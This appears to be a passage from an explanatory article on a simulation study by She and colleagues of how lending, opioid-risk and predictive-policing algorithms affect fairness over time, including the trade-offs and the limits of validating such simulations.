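| Loans to Black and White applicants | 768 | not reported | 3.2 points higher on average | The lender's approval rule |
| Opioid risk scores for men and women | 168 | 0.3% | 2.9% | The type of machine learning model |
| Police hot spots across districts | 105 | 0.7% | 21.5% | How much crime police discover outside hot spots |

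The rows use different measures, so they aren't comparable. In the loan simulation, unfairness meant the gap in approval rates between the two groups. One lending rule maximised the bank's profit, and the other gave people who would repay an equal chance of approval in both groups. The choice of rule explained 77% of the variation in how far the gap grew, and the gap grew less under the profit-maximising rule.

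This is plausible, because a bank that cares only about profit avoids risky loans. If a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only to people whose risk of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the example above, loans this safe raise borrowers' scores on average.

The profit-maximising bank isn't necessarily fairer, because the study measured the largest increase in the gap since launch, not the size of the gap. A bank whose gap stays at 20 percentage points has an increase of zero, while a bank whose gap grows from 2 points to 12 has an increase of 10, even though its gap is smaller throughout. A developer should look at both the size of the gap and its growth before giving up on the equal-chance rule.

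In the policing simulation, discovering more crime outside the predicted hot spots made the distribution of hot spots fairer, which agrees with the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. But among the best combinations, the fairer ones discovered fewer crimes in total. For opioid scores, She and colleagues found no strong conflict between fairness and accuracy, so repairing one failure doesn't always make another much worse.

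Testing 33 well-chosen combinations for the loan system took 6 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours for all 768, and identified nearly the same influential factors. Finding out how real people respond to decisions is much harder than running the simulations. She et al. didn't check their simulations against real outcomes, which would have meant deliberately deploying possibly unfair systems. They point out that their results agree with earlier theoretical work on lending and policing, but they took many of their assumptions from the same body of research, so the agreement is weak evidence. They suggest comparing the simulation with real data after launch and correcting it when the two differ, but by then the system's decisions will already have affected some people.
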